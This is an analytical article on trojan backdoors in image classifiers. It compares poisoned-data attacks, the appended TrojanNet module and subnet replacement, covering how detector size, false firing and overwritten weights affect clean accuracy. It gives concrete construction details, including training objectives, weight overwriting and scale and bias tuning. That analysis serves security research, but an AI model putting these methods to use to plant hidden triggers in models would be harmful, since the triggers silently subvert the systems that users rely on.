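# Small trojan modules attached to neural networks: their effect on clean accuracy and the size of a trigger detector

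## What an attached trigger detector is and how its cost is measured

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has put into a neural network. The network works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an output that the attacker chose in advance. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built an early example in a traffic-sign recogniser. The network labelled about 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note at the bottom.

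Training produces most backdoors and spreads them through the network in ways that nobody planned. Some attacks instead leave a trained network almost unchanged and attach a very small module that recognises the trigger. Researchers can measure how much the module lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and how small it can be, both of which are hard to measure in other backdoors.

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a set of weights, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function φ. The output of a whole layer is a_i = φ(w_i·a_{i−1} + b_i), where a_{i−1} is the previous layer's output, w_i the weights and b_i the biases. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and training sets their values. Most layers in image networks are convolutional,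 meaning that their neurons are grouped into channels and all neurons in a channel apply the same small filter of weights at different places in the picture. A classifier is a network that outputs one score per class and labels each input with the highest-scoring class.

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. A backdoor needs a trigger detector, which responds only to the trigger, and a payload, which is the behavior that the detector activates. In image classifiers, the payload is usually one fixed label.

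### Learned from poisoned data or attached after training

The idea of a separate detector is as old as the attack. Gu and colleagues sketched a design with two networks side by side, one to classify the input and one to recognise the trigger, and a final layer to merge their outputs. They did not use this design because in their scenario the customer orders a network of a fixed design and would notice extra parts. Instead, they poisoned the training data by stamping the trigger on some of the images and changing those images' labels, then trained the network as usual.

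Some kind of trigger detector does form under this treatment. Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that seemed dedicated to the trigger in a handwritten-digit classifier. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign network, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present. These findings are good evidence that the detector exists, but its size is hard to judge from them because nobody can say exactly which parts of the network belong to it.

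The effect on accuracy is just as hard to isolate. For the digit classifier, the error on clean images ranged from 0.05 percentage points below to 0.17 points above that of a network without the backdoor. For traffic signs, average clean accuracy went from 90.0% to 89.3%, 87.1% or 90.2%, depending on which of three triggers was used. Some of this movement is probably ordinary training noise. In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) trained the same image classifier ten times with different random seeds, and the copies' accuracy ranged from 93.25% to 94.00% before any attack. A shift of a few tenths of a point after retraining is therefore weak evidence of the backdoor's effect.

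Attaching the detector after training removes this noise, because the attacker starts from a finished network, the host model, and does not retrain it. Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, trained a small trigger detector on its own and then wired it into finished classifiers as a bypass from input to output. Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, did much the same with a 32-neuron module called TrojanNet. Both are appended modules: the trojan part sits beside the host, whose own weights stay as they were. Qi and colleagues took another route, subnet replacement, and overwrote a narrow path of the host's existing weights with a detector. (Surveys group these attacks differently. Wang, Hassan and Akhtar (2022), in *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning*, separate attacks that poison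 training data from those that do not, while Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, use five families, including one for changes to a few individual neurons.)

### The switch equation

Tang and colleagues write a network with a backdoor as

y = g(x)h(x) + f(x)(1 − h(x)), with h(x) between 0 and 1.

Here x is the input, and f(x) is the host model's output, a list of class probabilities. The payload's output, g(x), is a list of the same length. The trigger detector's output, h(x), is a single number, 1 for "trigger present" and 0 for "absent". The user receives y, which equals f(x) when h(x) is 0 and g(x) when h(x) is 1.

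Suppose a classifier has two classes, cat and dog, and an attacker wants it to output dog. For some photograph, the host gives cat 0.8 and dog 0.2, while the payload always gives cat 0.01 and dog 0.99. The answer is cat when h = 0 and dog when h = 1. When h = 0.5, the mixture gives cat 0.405 and dog 0.595, so even a detector output halfway between 0 and 1 changes the label.

Tang and colleagues remark that poisoned-data backdoors implicitly contain the same g and h, although training never separates them. In an attached backdoor, they are separate components that can be removed and tested alone. Li and colleagues build a strictly binary switch from seven standard operations, because neural networks have no if/else statement. The detector's score becomes a mask of all ones or all zeros, which multiplies the attacker's output. The opposite mask multiplies the host's output, and the module adds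 the two products. TrojanNet instead takes a weighted sum and rescales it, which changes the host's probabilities on every input. When the module outputs zeros, the order of those probabilities is preserved, so the predicted label stays the same and accuracy is unaffected.

### How far clean accuracy can move

An upper limit on the damage follows almost at once. Take n ordinary test images and suppose the detector fires on k of them. On the other n − k images h is 0, so the output is the host's output, and each image that was right before is still right and each that was wrong is still wrong. Only the k images can change. In the worst case the host had all of them right and the payload gets all of them wrong, which costs k/n of accuracy. In the best case the reverse happens and accuracy rises by k/n. So

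|clean accuracy before − clean accuracy after| ≤ false firing rate,

where the false firing rate is k/n, the share of ordinary inputs on which the detector fires. The size of the host does not enter into it, nor does the choice of payload.

If the payload always outputs one fixed label, the drop in clean accuracy is exactly q(a − s), where q is the false firing rate, a is the host's accuracy on the clean images that set off the detector, and s is the share of those images that belong to the attacker's class. With a thousand classes, s is usually tiny, so the drop is a little less than the false firing rate. If a detector fires on 0.1% of clean images and the host classifies three quarters of those correctly, the drop is about 0.075 percentage points.

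A trained detector's output is seldom exactly zero. Tang and colleagues counted their module as not firing when every one of its outputs stayed below 0.0001. In the switch equation, an output that small can change a label only when the host's leading class and the attacker's class are almost tied, so the limit holds except in a few such cases. A detector with larger nonzero outputs on clean inputs needs a stricter definition of firing that counts every input whose label those outputs could change.

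The inequality also lets us use a measured drop in accuracy to estimate the minimum rate at which the detector fires on ordinary inputs. Li and colleagues report that their module lowered accuracy on normal samples by up to 1.4 points across five host models. If the switch was the only change to the host, then the detector must have fired on at least about 1.4% of ordinary test images in the model with the largest drop. An attached module can therefore reduce clean accuracy, and the size of the reduction depends on how well the detector avoids firing on ordinary inputs.

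This is a different quantity from the precision of 97.4% and recall of 89.3% that Li and colleagues report for the detector itself, on photographs collected from 30 users. Recall is the share of triggered images that the detector catches. Precision is the share of its firings that are correct, and it depends on the mix of images in the test. Those two figures would mean that the detector fires on 2.4% of ordinary photographs if the test had equal numbers of triggered and ordinary ones, but on only 0.24% if it had ten ordinary photographs for every triggered one.

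An attacker can also lower the false firing rate without improving the detector, by choosing a trigger that never appears in ordinary data. Gu and colleagues put their trigger, which was a single bright pixel in one version, in the bottom right corner of handwritten digit images, after checking that this corner is always dark in clean images. Almost any detector that reads that pixel will have no false firings on that dataset. The minimum size of a detector therefore depends partly on the data it has to ignore, and a result on handwritten digits may not carry over to street photographs.

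All of this assumes that the host is intact when h = 0, and overwriting breaks the assumption. When the attacker writes the detector over part of the host, the network that answers ordinary inputs is no longer f but a damaged version, f′. The clean accuracy drop then splits into two parts:

drop = (accuracy of f − accuracy of f′) + (accuracy of f′ − accuracy of the finished network).

The false firing rate limits only the second bracket. The first is the accuracy lost by removing part of the host, and it can be large even if the detector never fires on an ordinary image. Qi and colleagues name the same two causes, and attribute the loss from the removed subnet mainly to the host's architecture and the false positives to the quality of the detector. Removing one channel hardly affects a wide network but may greatly reduce the accuracy of a compact one. Their median drops on the CIFAR-10 image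 set fit this pattern, at 0.24 points for the wide VGG-16 and 9.37 for the small MobileNet-V2.

### What "no measurable change" means

Papers on attached detectors often report a clean accuracy drop of zero. Such a zero has a resolution, and two separate things set it.

The number of test images limits how low a false firing rate a test can establish. If a detector fires falsely on a fraction p of clean images, the chance of seeing no false firing in n independent images is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, so zero firings in n images are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true rate up to about 3/n. Medical statisticians use this "rule of three" for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of clinical evidence, warns that zero detected events do not show that a treatment is harmless. The upper limit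 is 0.006% for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the standard thousand-class photograph collection, and 0.03% for a test set of 10,000 images. Qi and colleagues tested one backdoored model on 9 clean photographs and it labelled all 9 correctly, which by the exact formula still allows an error rate of up to 28%.

The rule applies to a count of events. An unchanged accuracy figure is weaker evidence than a count of zero, because an image that goes from right to wrong can cancel another that goes from wrong to right. Such cancellation should be rare with an appended module and a fixed-label payload, since the detector would have to misfire on an image that the host had misclassified and that belongs to the attacker's class. It is common after overwriting or retraining. The clearest test is to compare the predicted labels image by image before and after the attack and report how many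 changed.

Rounding also limits how precisely a small drop can be measured. In a table with one decimal place, a drop of 0.0 can be anything below 0.05 points, which is up to 25 images on ImageNet's validation set. If the table instead rounds the two accuracies separately and they agree, the true difference can be almost 0.1 points. Rounding to one decimal place matters more than sample size once a test set has more than about 6,000 images, because 3/6,000 is 0.05%. A paper's text can also be less precise than its table. For example, Tang and colleagues write that TrojanNet's drop is 0% on all four tasks, but their table lists 0.1% for two of them.

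### Three ways to count size

"Small" is no more standardised than "zero". Papers describe detectors by at least three quantities that can differ by factors of a thousand.

Working parameters are the weights and biases that compute the detector's output. Overwritten parameters are all the host weights that the attacker changed to install it. There are more of these because a detector inside a host must be isolated. Qi and colleagues set every connection between the detector's path and the rest of the network to zero, so that neither disturbs the other. For example, a convolutional layer with 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has about 2.36 million weights. A detector one channel wide uses a single filter there, which has 9 working weights. Isolating it means zeroing the other 511 filters that lead into its channel and the other 511 that lead out of the detector's channel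 in the previous layer, which together hold 9,198 weights. The attacker therefore overwrites 9,207 weights in this layer, including the 9 working ones. An appended module adds parameters but overwrites none.

The third quantity is the detector's size as a share of the host's, which depends as much on the host as on the detector. A detector with 1,000 parameters is roughly 0.0007% of VGG-16, which has about 138 million, and 0.03% of MobileNet-V2, which has about 3.5 million. The share also depends on which count the author divided by the host's total. Qi and colleagues put their detector at less than 0.05% of VGG-16's "capacity", which could refer to more than one count.

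Neuron counts are also hard to compare, because a neuron has one weight for each input. A neuron that reads a black-and-white patch of 4 × 4 pixels has 17 parameters, including the bias, while one that reads a whole colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,529. The number of working parameters is therefore the fairest measure of how small a detector can be, and the number of overwritten parameters is the better guide to how much installing it might reduce the host's clean accuracy.

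## TrojanNet: a 32-neuron module beside the host model

Tang and colleagues wanted a module that an attacker could train once, attach to almost any image classifier, and use to force any of its labels. TrojanNet therefore distinguishes thousands of triggers and maps each to its own label. Most of the module's parameters are used to choose the label, so the headline figure of 32 neurons is a poor measure of its size.

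TrojanNet here means only the module of Tang and colleagues, but the name has other uses. In *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (2020), a TrojanNet is a complete second network inside the weights of a carrier network. A secret key determines a permutation (reordering) of the weights in each layer, and the reordered weights perform a hidden task. Training adjusts the same weights for both tasks at once, so there is no small separate part to measure. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists this permutation method as TrojanNet, while Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in work on finding backdoors from a network's weights, use the word for any network that contains a backdoor.

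### The trigger and the detector

Each trigger is a patch of 4 × 4 pixels, of which 5 are black (value 0) and 11 are white (value 1). The black pixels can be placed in 16!/(5!·11!) = 4,368 ways, and each arrangement is a separate trigger. These make up about one in fifteen of the 65,536 patterns that sixteen black-or-white pixels can form. Tang and colleagues chose them because they are rare in clean inputs. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and few are exactly black or exactly white.

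The module receives only the pixel values from a 4 × 4 region that the attacker fixed in advance, as a list of 16 numbers. A mask of zeros and ones, the same size as the image, selects this region. The host receives the whole image as usual.

Inside the module, the 16 values pass through four layers of eight neurons each, which make up the 32 neurons, and then through an output layer with one neuron per trigger. In the architecture that Tang and colleagues print, the 32 neurons use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the output neurons use the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Their text mentions only the sigmoid, but the choice does not affect the number of parameters. An output close to 1 means that the corresponding trigger is present. The output neuron that detects a trigger also raises the score of the attacker's label,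 so the trigger detector and the payload are not separate parts.

The fourth layer passes only eight numbers to the output layer. Each output neuron takes a weighted sum of them, so it can only separate inputs with a flat boundary in eight-dimensional space. For a neuron to respond only to its own trigger, that trigger must lie on one side of the boundary, with the other 4,367 triggers and every ordinary patch on the other side. The earlier layers have to arrange the inputs so that such a boundary exists for every trigger. Tang and colleagues remark that a smaller module could classify the triggers, but that they needed the extra neurons to keep it from responding to other inputs. They chose the structure by experiment, so 32 neurons may well not be the smallest size that works.

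"Silent" here means that every output is close to zero. To get this behaviour, Tang and colleagues used what they call denoising training, in which they trained the module on the 4,368 triggers together with "noisy" inputs, for which every output should be zero. The noisy inputs included black-and-white patterns outside the trigger set and random patches from photographs. Training lasted 1,000 epochs. For the first 300, they used only triggers, in random batches of 2,000, and then they raised the amount of noise by 10% every 100 epochs. They stopped when the module classified the triggers accurately and stayed silent on randomly chosen noise.

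Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) rebuilt TrojanNet for *TrojanZoo*, a platform for comparing backdoor attacks under the same conditions. They describe the host as keeping its predictive power on clean inputs, and note that the added layers make the attack easier to find if someone checks the network against its specification. During the rebuild, they found several conflicts between the TrojanNet paper and its original code, asked the paper's first author about them, and listed them in the TrojanZoo documentation.

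One of the conflicts concerns what the module outputs when there is no trigger. The original code gives "no trigger" its own class and output neuron, and TrojanZoo does the same. In TrojanZoo, the module's outputs are probabilities that add up to 1, so they cannot all be zero. On a clean patch, nearly all the probability should go to the extra output, which has no effect on the host's labels. TrojanZoo also draws its training noise at random from all black-and-white patterns, so about one noise sample in fifteen must be a real trigger labeled "no trigger", unless a later step removes it. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, describe leaving the triggers out of the noise.

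### How the merge layer decides the label

To attach the module, the attacker picks one trigger for each label to be forced and deletes the output neurons of all the other triggers. Labels without a trigger get a constant zero. The module's output is now a list as long as the host's, and a merge layer combines the two:

y = softmax(αt/τ + (1 − α)p/τ).

Here p is the host's list of class probabilities and t is the module's list of outputs. The weight α sets the module's influence, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the result favours the highest score. The softmax function turns a list of scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Tang and colleagues set α = 0.7 and τ = 0.1, so the formula becomes

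y = softmax(7t + 3p).

Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the predicted label is the class with the largest value of 7t + 3p. When the module outputs all zeros, this is the host's top class.

Now suppose that one of the module's outputs, t_j, is above zero and the rest are zero. The host's leading class has the score 3p_top and class j has the score 7t_j + 3p_j. The label changes to j when the second score is larger, that is, when

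t_j > (3/7)(p_top − p_j).

The bracket is the host's margin, the difference between its probability for the leading class and its probability for the attacker's class. The module changes the label when its output exceeds 3/7 (about 43%) of this margin. For example, if the host assigns 0.80 to "stop sign" and 0.10 to the attacker's class, "speed limit", the margin is 0.70 and the output must exceed 0.30. Because the margin is never larger than 1, an output above 3/7 changes the label whatever the host predicts.

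The same inequality applies to false alarms. If the host scores its top two classes at 0.41 and 0.40, a module output of 0.005 is enough to swap them. An output of 0.0001, the threshold below which Tang and colleagues counted the module as silent, can change the label only if the margin is below about 0.00023.

For other weights, the fraction 3/7 becomes (1 − α)/α. With α = 0.9, the module would need only a ninth of the margin. Triggers would then work even if the module detected them with less confidence, but weak responses to ordinary patches would also change more labels. Tang and colleagues note this trade-off and say α should lie between 0.5 and 1. In their tests, the module recognised all triggers with a confidence of 1.0, so they didn't need a weight above 0.7.

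### Nine parameters for every label

Tang and colleagues give the module's size as 32 neurons and as 0.01% of the parameters of VGG-16. The printed architecture allows an exact count. Each neuron in the first layer has 16 weights and a bias, which makes 8 × 17 = 136 parameters. Each neuron in the other three layers has 8 weights and a bias, which makes 3 × 8 × 9 = 216. The 32 neurons together have 352 parameters. Each output neuron then adds 8 weights and a bias, so a module for L labels has

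352 + 9L

working parameters. That is 361 for a single label, 9,352 for the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, and 39,664 for all 4,368 triggers. In the ImageNet version, the 32 neurons hold less than 4% of the parameters, and the full count of neurons is 1,032.

Tang and colleagues put the module at 0.01% of the host model's parameters, which is roughly 13,800 parameters for VGG-16. That figure fits only the trimmed ImageNet version, which comes to 0.007% and rounds to 0.01%. The same paragraph of their paper describes the module as having 4,368 outputs, but that full version comes to 0.03%, about three times the published figure.

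The share also changes with the host. For the traffic-sign classifier in the tests, the module needs only 43 outputs and has 739 parameters, a thirteenth as many as the ImageNet version. But that host is so small that the module makes up between 0.05% and 0.13% of it, depending on how the host's convolutional layers handle image edges.

The module would have 256 more parameters if it read the three colour channels separately, because it would then have 48 inputs. TrojanZoo's version has 39,673 parameters even when the host has only ten labels, because it calculates probabilities over all 4,369 outputs, including the one for "no trigger", before selecting those it needs. All these figures leave out the mask, which is reasonable because its entries are constants and two coordinates are enough to describe it.

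Even the smallest version is probably far larger than necessary to detect one fixed trigger, because a single neuron with 17 parameters can pick out one black-and-white 4 × 4 pattern.

### Results on four image collections

Tang and colleagues attached TrojanNet to classifiers for four image datasets: German traffic signs (GTSRB), faces from YouTube videos, celebrity faces (Pubfig), and ImageNet. They gave every label in each dataset its own trigger, and the attack success rate was 100% on all four.

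Tang and colleagues compared TrojanNet with two methods that retrain the host. For BadNet, the poisoned-data attack of Gu and colleagues, they stamped triggers on an amount of data equal to 20% of the training set. TrojanAttack starts from a neuron near the end of the host, searches for a coloured patch that strongly activates it, and retrains the host on images with that patch. Tang and colleagues gave both methods a single target label and did not run them on ImageNet because retraining would have taken too long.

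| Image set | Labels with a trigger in TrojanNet | TrojanNet's working parameters | Host's clean accuracy | Drop with TrojanNet | Drop with TrojanAttack | Drop with BadNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 43 | 739 | 97.0% | 0.0 | 0.16 | 0.3 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 11,899 | 98.2% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Pubfig | 83 | 1,099 | 87.9% | 0.1 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 9,352 | 93.7% | 0.1 | not run | not run |

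The drops are in percentage points, and the parameter counts follow from the formula above. The retraining methods attacked nearly as well, with success rates between 97.2% and 100%. They reduced accuracy more than TrojanNet did on all three collections where Tang and colleagues ran them, although they had to serve only one label, compared with up to 1,283 for TrojanNet.

It is harder to say how much of that accuracy loss comes from the backdoor. Retraining alone can move accuracy by several tenths of a point, as the ten copies trained by Qi and colleagues showed, so the differences on traffic signs could be noise. BadNet's 3.4-point loss on Pubfig is too large to be noise. But Tang and colleagues did not include a host retrained for equally long on clean images, so we can't tell whether the poisoned images or the retraining itself caused that loss. The table does support the conclusion that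 attaching a module avoids both.

The difference is much wider when the retrained host has to learn several triggers. Tang and colleagues raised the number of target labels from one to two, four and eight. On traffic signs, BadNet's attack success rate fell from 97.4% to 96.5%, 67.8% and 52.3%, and its drop in clean accuracy grew from 0.3 to 2.4 points. On Pubfig, its success rate fell from 98.4% to 57.1% and the drop grew from 3.4 to 5.9 points. TrojanNet had 100% success and a 0% drop in every case.

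Tang and colleagues plausibly suggest that the amount of poisoned data caused BadNet's poor result. At 20% of the training set per label, eight labels require more poisoned images than there are clean ones. They also gave BadNet a series of grey patches as triggers, which may have been harder to tell apart than TrojanNet's black-and-white patterns. An attacker could presumably have tuned BadNet to do better than 52%. TrojanNet still has a structural advantage, because each extra label adds nine parameters and leaves the host's weights unchanged.

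### Is the drop zero or 0.1 points?

The claim of a 0% drop on all four tasks conflicts with the 0.1-point drops in the table for Pubfig and ImageNet. On the paper's public code page, *TrojanNet*, the account trx14 also reports that accuracy on the ImageNet validation set "drops 0.1% after injecting TrojanNet". For Pubfig, the two figures may refer to different versions of the attack. The 0% claim appears under a heading on single-label attacks, and the multi-label test also showed a 0% drop on Pubfig for up to eight labels. The 0.1-point drop is for the version with all 83 labels, which has more outputs that can fire by mistake. For ImageNet, Tang and colleagues report only the version with all 1,000 labels, so 0.1 points is the figure to use.

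PortSwigger's *TrojanNet is a simple yet effective attack on machine learning models*, a news article about the paper, repeats the stronger claim and explains that accuracy is preserved because the host is not retrained. That explanation covers damage to the host but omits false firing, the one way an appended module can still lower accuracy.

Tang and colleagues measured something close to the false firing rate when they tested the module alone on random patches from clean test images. Its output stayed at or below 0.0001 on 99.98% of patches from GTSRB, 99.95% from YouTube Face, 99.88% from Pubfig, 99.85% from ImageNet and 99.95% from pictures of speech recordings. On ImageNet, about one patch in 670 produced a larger output. If the module responds equally often at its fixed location, it does so on about 75 of the 50,000 validation images. The clean accuracy drop cannot exceed the false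 firing rate, so it should be at most about 0.15 points.

The reported 0.1 and the other three values are within this limit. The two collections with the lowest silence rates are also the two with a measurable drop. This agreement makes the table more believable than the text.

However, there are reasons to expect a drop well below the limit. Many of the outputs above 0.0001 must have been too weak to overcome the host's margin. Tang and colleagues also seem to have tested the module with all its outputs, but the ImageNet version keeps only 1,000 of them. If each false firing involves one output and all outputs are equally likely to fire falsely, only 23% of the false firings remain, or about 17 images. That is a drop of 0.03 points, which rounds to 0.0 in a table with one decimal place.

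The host's 93.7% accuracy in the table raises another doubt. Tang and colleagues list VGG-16 and Inception-v3 as their ImageNet models, which reach roughly 71% and 78% when only the first guess counts. The 93.7% matches Inception-v3's usual score when any of its five best guesses may be correct. False firings barely lower this score, because each one puts the attacker's label first and pushes out only the fifth guess. The image still counts as correct unless the right label was in fifth place.

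False firing may therefore explain only part of the 0.1 points. Rounding could account for the rest, since two accuracies that differ by a hundredth of a point can be 0.1 apart after each is rounded. The true drop on ImageNet is probably between zero and 0.15 points. Counting the images whose label changed would settle the size of the drop.

The Pubfig result is even harder to interpret, because it is unclear how many images it is based on. Tang and colleagues variously report 83, 85 and 65 people in the collection, and either 13,838 images or 6,500, of which 650 are for testing. The accuracy of 87.9% cannot come from a single test on 650 images, because 571 correct answers would give 87.8% and 572 would give 88.0%. If the test set was about that size, one image would change the accuracy by about 0.15 percentage points, so a difference of 0.1 would mean nothing. The drop of zero for traffic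 signs is more reliable, because that test set has 12,630 images and a drop that rounds to 0.0 is at most six images.

### What happens to the host's confidence

Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability. When the module is inactive, the merge layer preserves the ranking of the classes but changes their probabilities, and the change is drastic when the host has many classes.

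Take an ImageNet classifier that is completely certain of its answer, with a probability of 1 for one class and 0 for the other 999. The module is silent, so the scores that enter the softmax are 3 for the leading class and 0 for each of the others. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e⁰ is 1, the leading class ends up with

20.1 / (20.1 + 999) ≈ 0.02.

The host's confidence was 100%, and the combined network's is 2%. This is the maximum for a clean image while the module outputs zeros, because lower confidence from the host lowers the combined figure. The label is still correct, so measured accuracy does not change.

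The softmax was meant to prevent low confidence on clean inputs. Tang and colleagues first considered a plain weighted sum, 0.7t + 0.3p, but rejected it because confidence on clean inputs could never rise above 30%, which would make the network less credible. The softmax solves this only when there are few classes. Under the softmax formula, a completely certain host keeps 69% confidence with 10 classes, 32% with the 43 traffic signs, 20% with the 83 people of Pubfig and 1.5% with the 1,283 people of YouTube Face. With more than 47 classes, its confidence is lower than the 30% it would have with the plain sum.

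This happens because softmax is designed for raw scores, which can be far apart, but here it receives probabilities, which differ by at most 1. After scaling, the leading class can be at most three units ahead, which gives it about twenty times the weight of any other single class, but the other 999 classes together easily outweigh it. A lower temperature would help when the host is certain, but no single temperature restores the host's original probabilities on every image. At τ = 0.033, a prediction of 100% for one of 1,000 classes would become 90%, while a 60–40 split between two classes would leave the first choice at about 18%.

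For a triggered image, when the module is fully certain of the trigger and the host is fully certain of some other class, the scores are 7 for the attacker's label, 3 for the host's class and 0 for the other 998 classes. The attacker's label then receives about 52% confidence. A system that accepts only answers with at least 50% confidence would reject every clean image and accept the triggered ones. Its users would quickly notice the fault, even though clean accuracy falls by no more than 0.1 points.

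All of this follows from the published formula, but the original code differs from it. According to TrojanZoo's documentation, the code adds the module's output to the host's without the weights 0.7 and 0.3. If it does nothing else to the sum, the host's probabilities stay the same whenever the module outputs zeros. If it also applies a softmax with a temperature of 0.1, the leading score is 10, and a host that is certain of its answer keeps 96% of its confidence with 1,000 classes. With a softmax and no temperature, it would keep only 0.3%. It is unclear from the documentation which of these the code does, so the 2% follows from the published formula but may not apply to the program that produced the published results.

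With unweighted addition, the module's output would also have to exceed the host's full margin to flip a label, rather than three sevenths of it as in the paper's formula. This makes false alarms less likely, but the two classes tie when the host and the module are both completely certain. The paper's formula avoids such ties by keeping α above 0.5. TrojanZoo's version keeps the weights and doubles the module's output, and its documentation says the first author confirmed that this should work. With its default settings, it appears to compute softmax(14t + 3p). On a 1,000-class host, confidence on clean images would then have the same 2% ceiling, while confidence on triggered images would reach 99.9%.

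Tang and colleagues report accuracy but no measurement of confidence, although comparing the host's probabilities before and after the attack would have been easy. The distortion is a flaw of this merge layer. An appended module need not have this effect, because under the switch equation the user receives the host's own probabilities whenever the detector does not fire.

### Triggers that move

TrojanNet has a 100% success rate when the trigger is in exactly the right place. Tang and colleagues tried triggers at many positions on Pubfig images and found that the attack worked only near the region that the mask selects. Moving the trigger could also reduce BadNet's success rate from 98.4% to 0%.

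To loosen this restriction, they added the Trigger Recognizer, a five-layer convolutional network that searches the whole image for a trigger and passes the pattern it finds to TrojanNet. With the recognizer, the attack worked over a much larger part of the image.

The 32 neurons and the 0.01% do not include the Trigger Recognizer, and Tang and colleagues do not report its layer sizes. Even a modest five-layer design, with 3 × 3 filters, 16 channels in each of the first four layers and one in the last, would have 7,553 parameters for colour images, compared with TrojanNet's 1,099 on Pubfig. They also do not report a clean accuracy drop for TrojanNet and the recognizer together, so the 0.0 and 0.1 in their table apply only to triggers in a fixed place.

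Applying the small module at every position instead would require no new parameters, because the same weights could be reused, but it would cause too many false firings. A Pubfig image of 224 × 224 pixels has 221 × 221 = 48,841 positions for a 4 × 4 patch. The module responded to 0.12% of Pubfig patches, so a full scan would produce about 59 unwanted responses per clean image on average. Many would be too weak to change the label, but a single strong one would be enough to do so. To keep false firings below one image in a thousand, the detector would need an error rate of roughly one in 50 million per patch, tens of thousands of times lower than the rate that Tang and colleagues measured. TrojanNet avoids this problem by using a fixed mask, and much of its small size depends on that mask.

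## Subnet replacement: a one-channel detector written over part of the host

TrojanNet adds layers beside the host. In subnet replacement, the attacker instead overwrites one thin path through the host with a trigger detector, so the network keeps its shape and number of parameters. The host loses whatever that path contributed, which ranges from almost nothing in some networks to most of the accuracy in others.

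Qi and colleagues also wanted an attack that works without knowledge of the host's weights. Earlier attacks of this kind use gradients, which measure how the output changes with each weight, to search for the best weights to change in a particular host. Qi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows only the architecture, meaning the types and sizes of the layers, and they choose the path arbitrarily. The detector therefore cannot use anything the host has learned and has to recognise the trigger from the pixels alone, so its size is some evidence of what a complete detector needs. It also fits any host with the same architecture.

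### From a path to a detector

The path has a width W and contains between one and W neurons in each layer before the output layer. It contains exactly one neuron in the last of those layers and none in the output layer. In convolutional layers, the path uses whole channels instead of single neurons. A width of 1 was enough in most of the experiments.

Such a path is a complete small network that receives the image and ends in a single number, s(x). The attacker trains it separately from the host to minimise

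E[(s(x) − 0)² + λ(s(T(x)) − a)²].

Here x is a clean image, T(x) is the same image with the trigger added, a is a large target value, and E is the average over clean images. The first term penalises any response to a clean image, the second penalises any response to a triggered image that differs from a, and λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The formula uses no class labels, so the attacker can train on unlabelled images. Qi and colleagues use a = 20 to illustrate the method. *Subnet Replacement* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), a shorter first paper on the attack, used a = 100.

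The attacker then copies the detector's trained weights into the chosen path and sets every weight between that path and the rest of the host to zero, in both directions, so the two share only the input image. In the output layer, they set the weight from the detector's last neuron to 1 for the attacker's label and 0 for all other labels.

### How the detector changes the label

The output layer sums its inputs, so the detector's output s(x) is added directly to the score of the attacker's label. If the rest of the host gives this label a score of z_t(x), the new score is z_t(x) + s(x). In an illustration by Qi and colleagues, a picture of a car scores 8 for "car" and 2 for "bird", the attacker's label. The detector adds 0 when the trigger is absent, so the answer is "car". When the trigger is present, it adds 20, which raises the score for "bird" to 22 and changes the answer to "bird".

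In general, the label changes when

s(x) > z_top(x) − z_t(x),

where z_top is the host's highest score. TrojanNet has a similar condition, but there the margin is a difference between probabilities and cannot exceed 1. Raw scores have no such limit, which is why the target value a has to be large. Working with raw scores also avoids the distortion that TrojanNet's merge layer causes. When the detector outputs 0, it does not alter the host's confidence at all. When it outputs 20, the network is almost certain of the wrong answer.

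Trained detectors rarely hit their targets of 0 for clean images and a for triggered ones exactly. For one MobileNet-V2 detector on ImageNet, the clean and triggered outputs were less than 0.1 apart, and the clean outputs were not centred on zero. To correct this, the attack raises the weight of the final link from 1 to 100 and sets the bias of the attacker's label to −130, so the detector contributes 100(s(x) − 1.3). Subtracting 1.3 brings typical clean outputs close to zero, and multiplying by 100 widens the gap to almost 10.

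A larger link weight makes the trigger work more often, but it also magnifies the scatter among the clean outputs, which can push more clean images into the attacker's class. A bias that is too low causes the opposite error, because it lowers the score for the attacker's label and clean images that belong to that class receive other labels.

### How much accuracy the host loses

For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, Qi and colleagues trained ten hosts of each architecture and wrote the same detector into all ten. For ImageNet, they took one published model of each architecture and wrote the detector over ten randomly chosen paths, one at a time. The test sets had 10,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 50,000 for ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell in all 70 runs.

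| Image set | Host | Median success rate | Median drop in clean accuracy | Smallest and largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 100.00% | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-40 | 99.66% | 0.64 | 0.05 to 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 99.74% | 3.45 | 1.36 to 65.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet-V2 | 99.65% | 9.37 | 5.85 to 19.30 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 99.92% | 1.28 | 0.58 to 4.06 |
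| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 100.00% | 5.68 | 2.27 to 18.35 |
| ImageNet | MobileNet-V2 | 99.91% | 13.56 | 7.78 to 32.91 |

The drops are in percentage points. The attack success rate hardly varies, so the detector works in every host, but the loss of clean accuracy differs from host to host.

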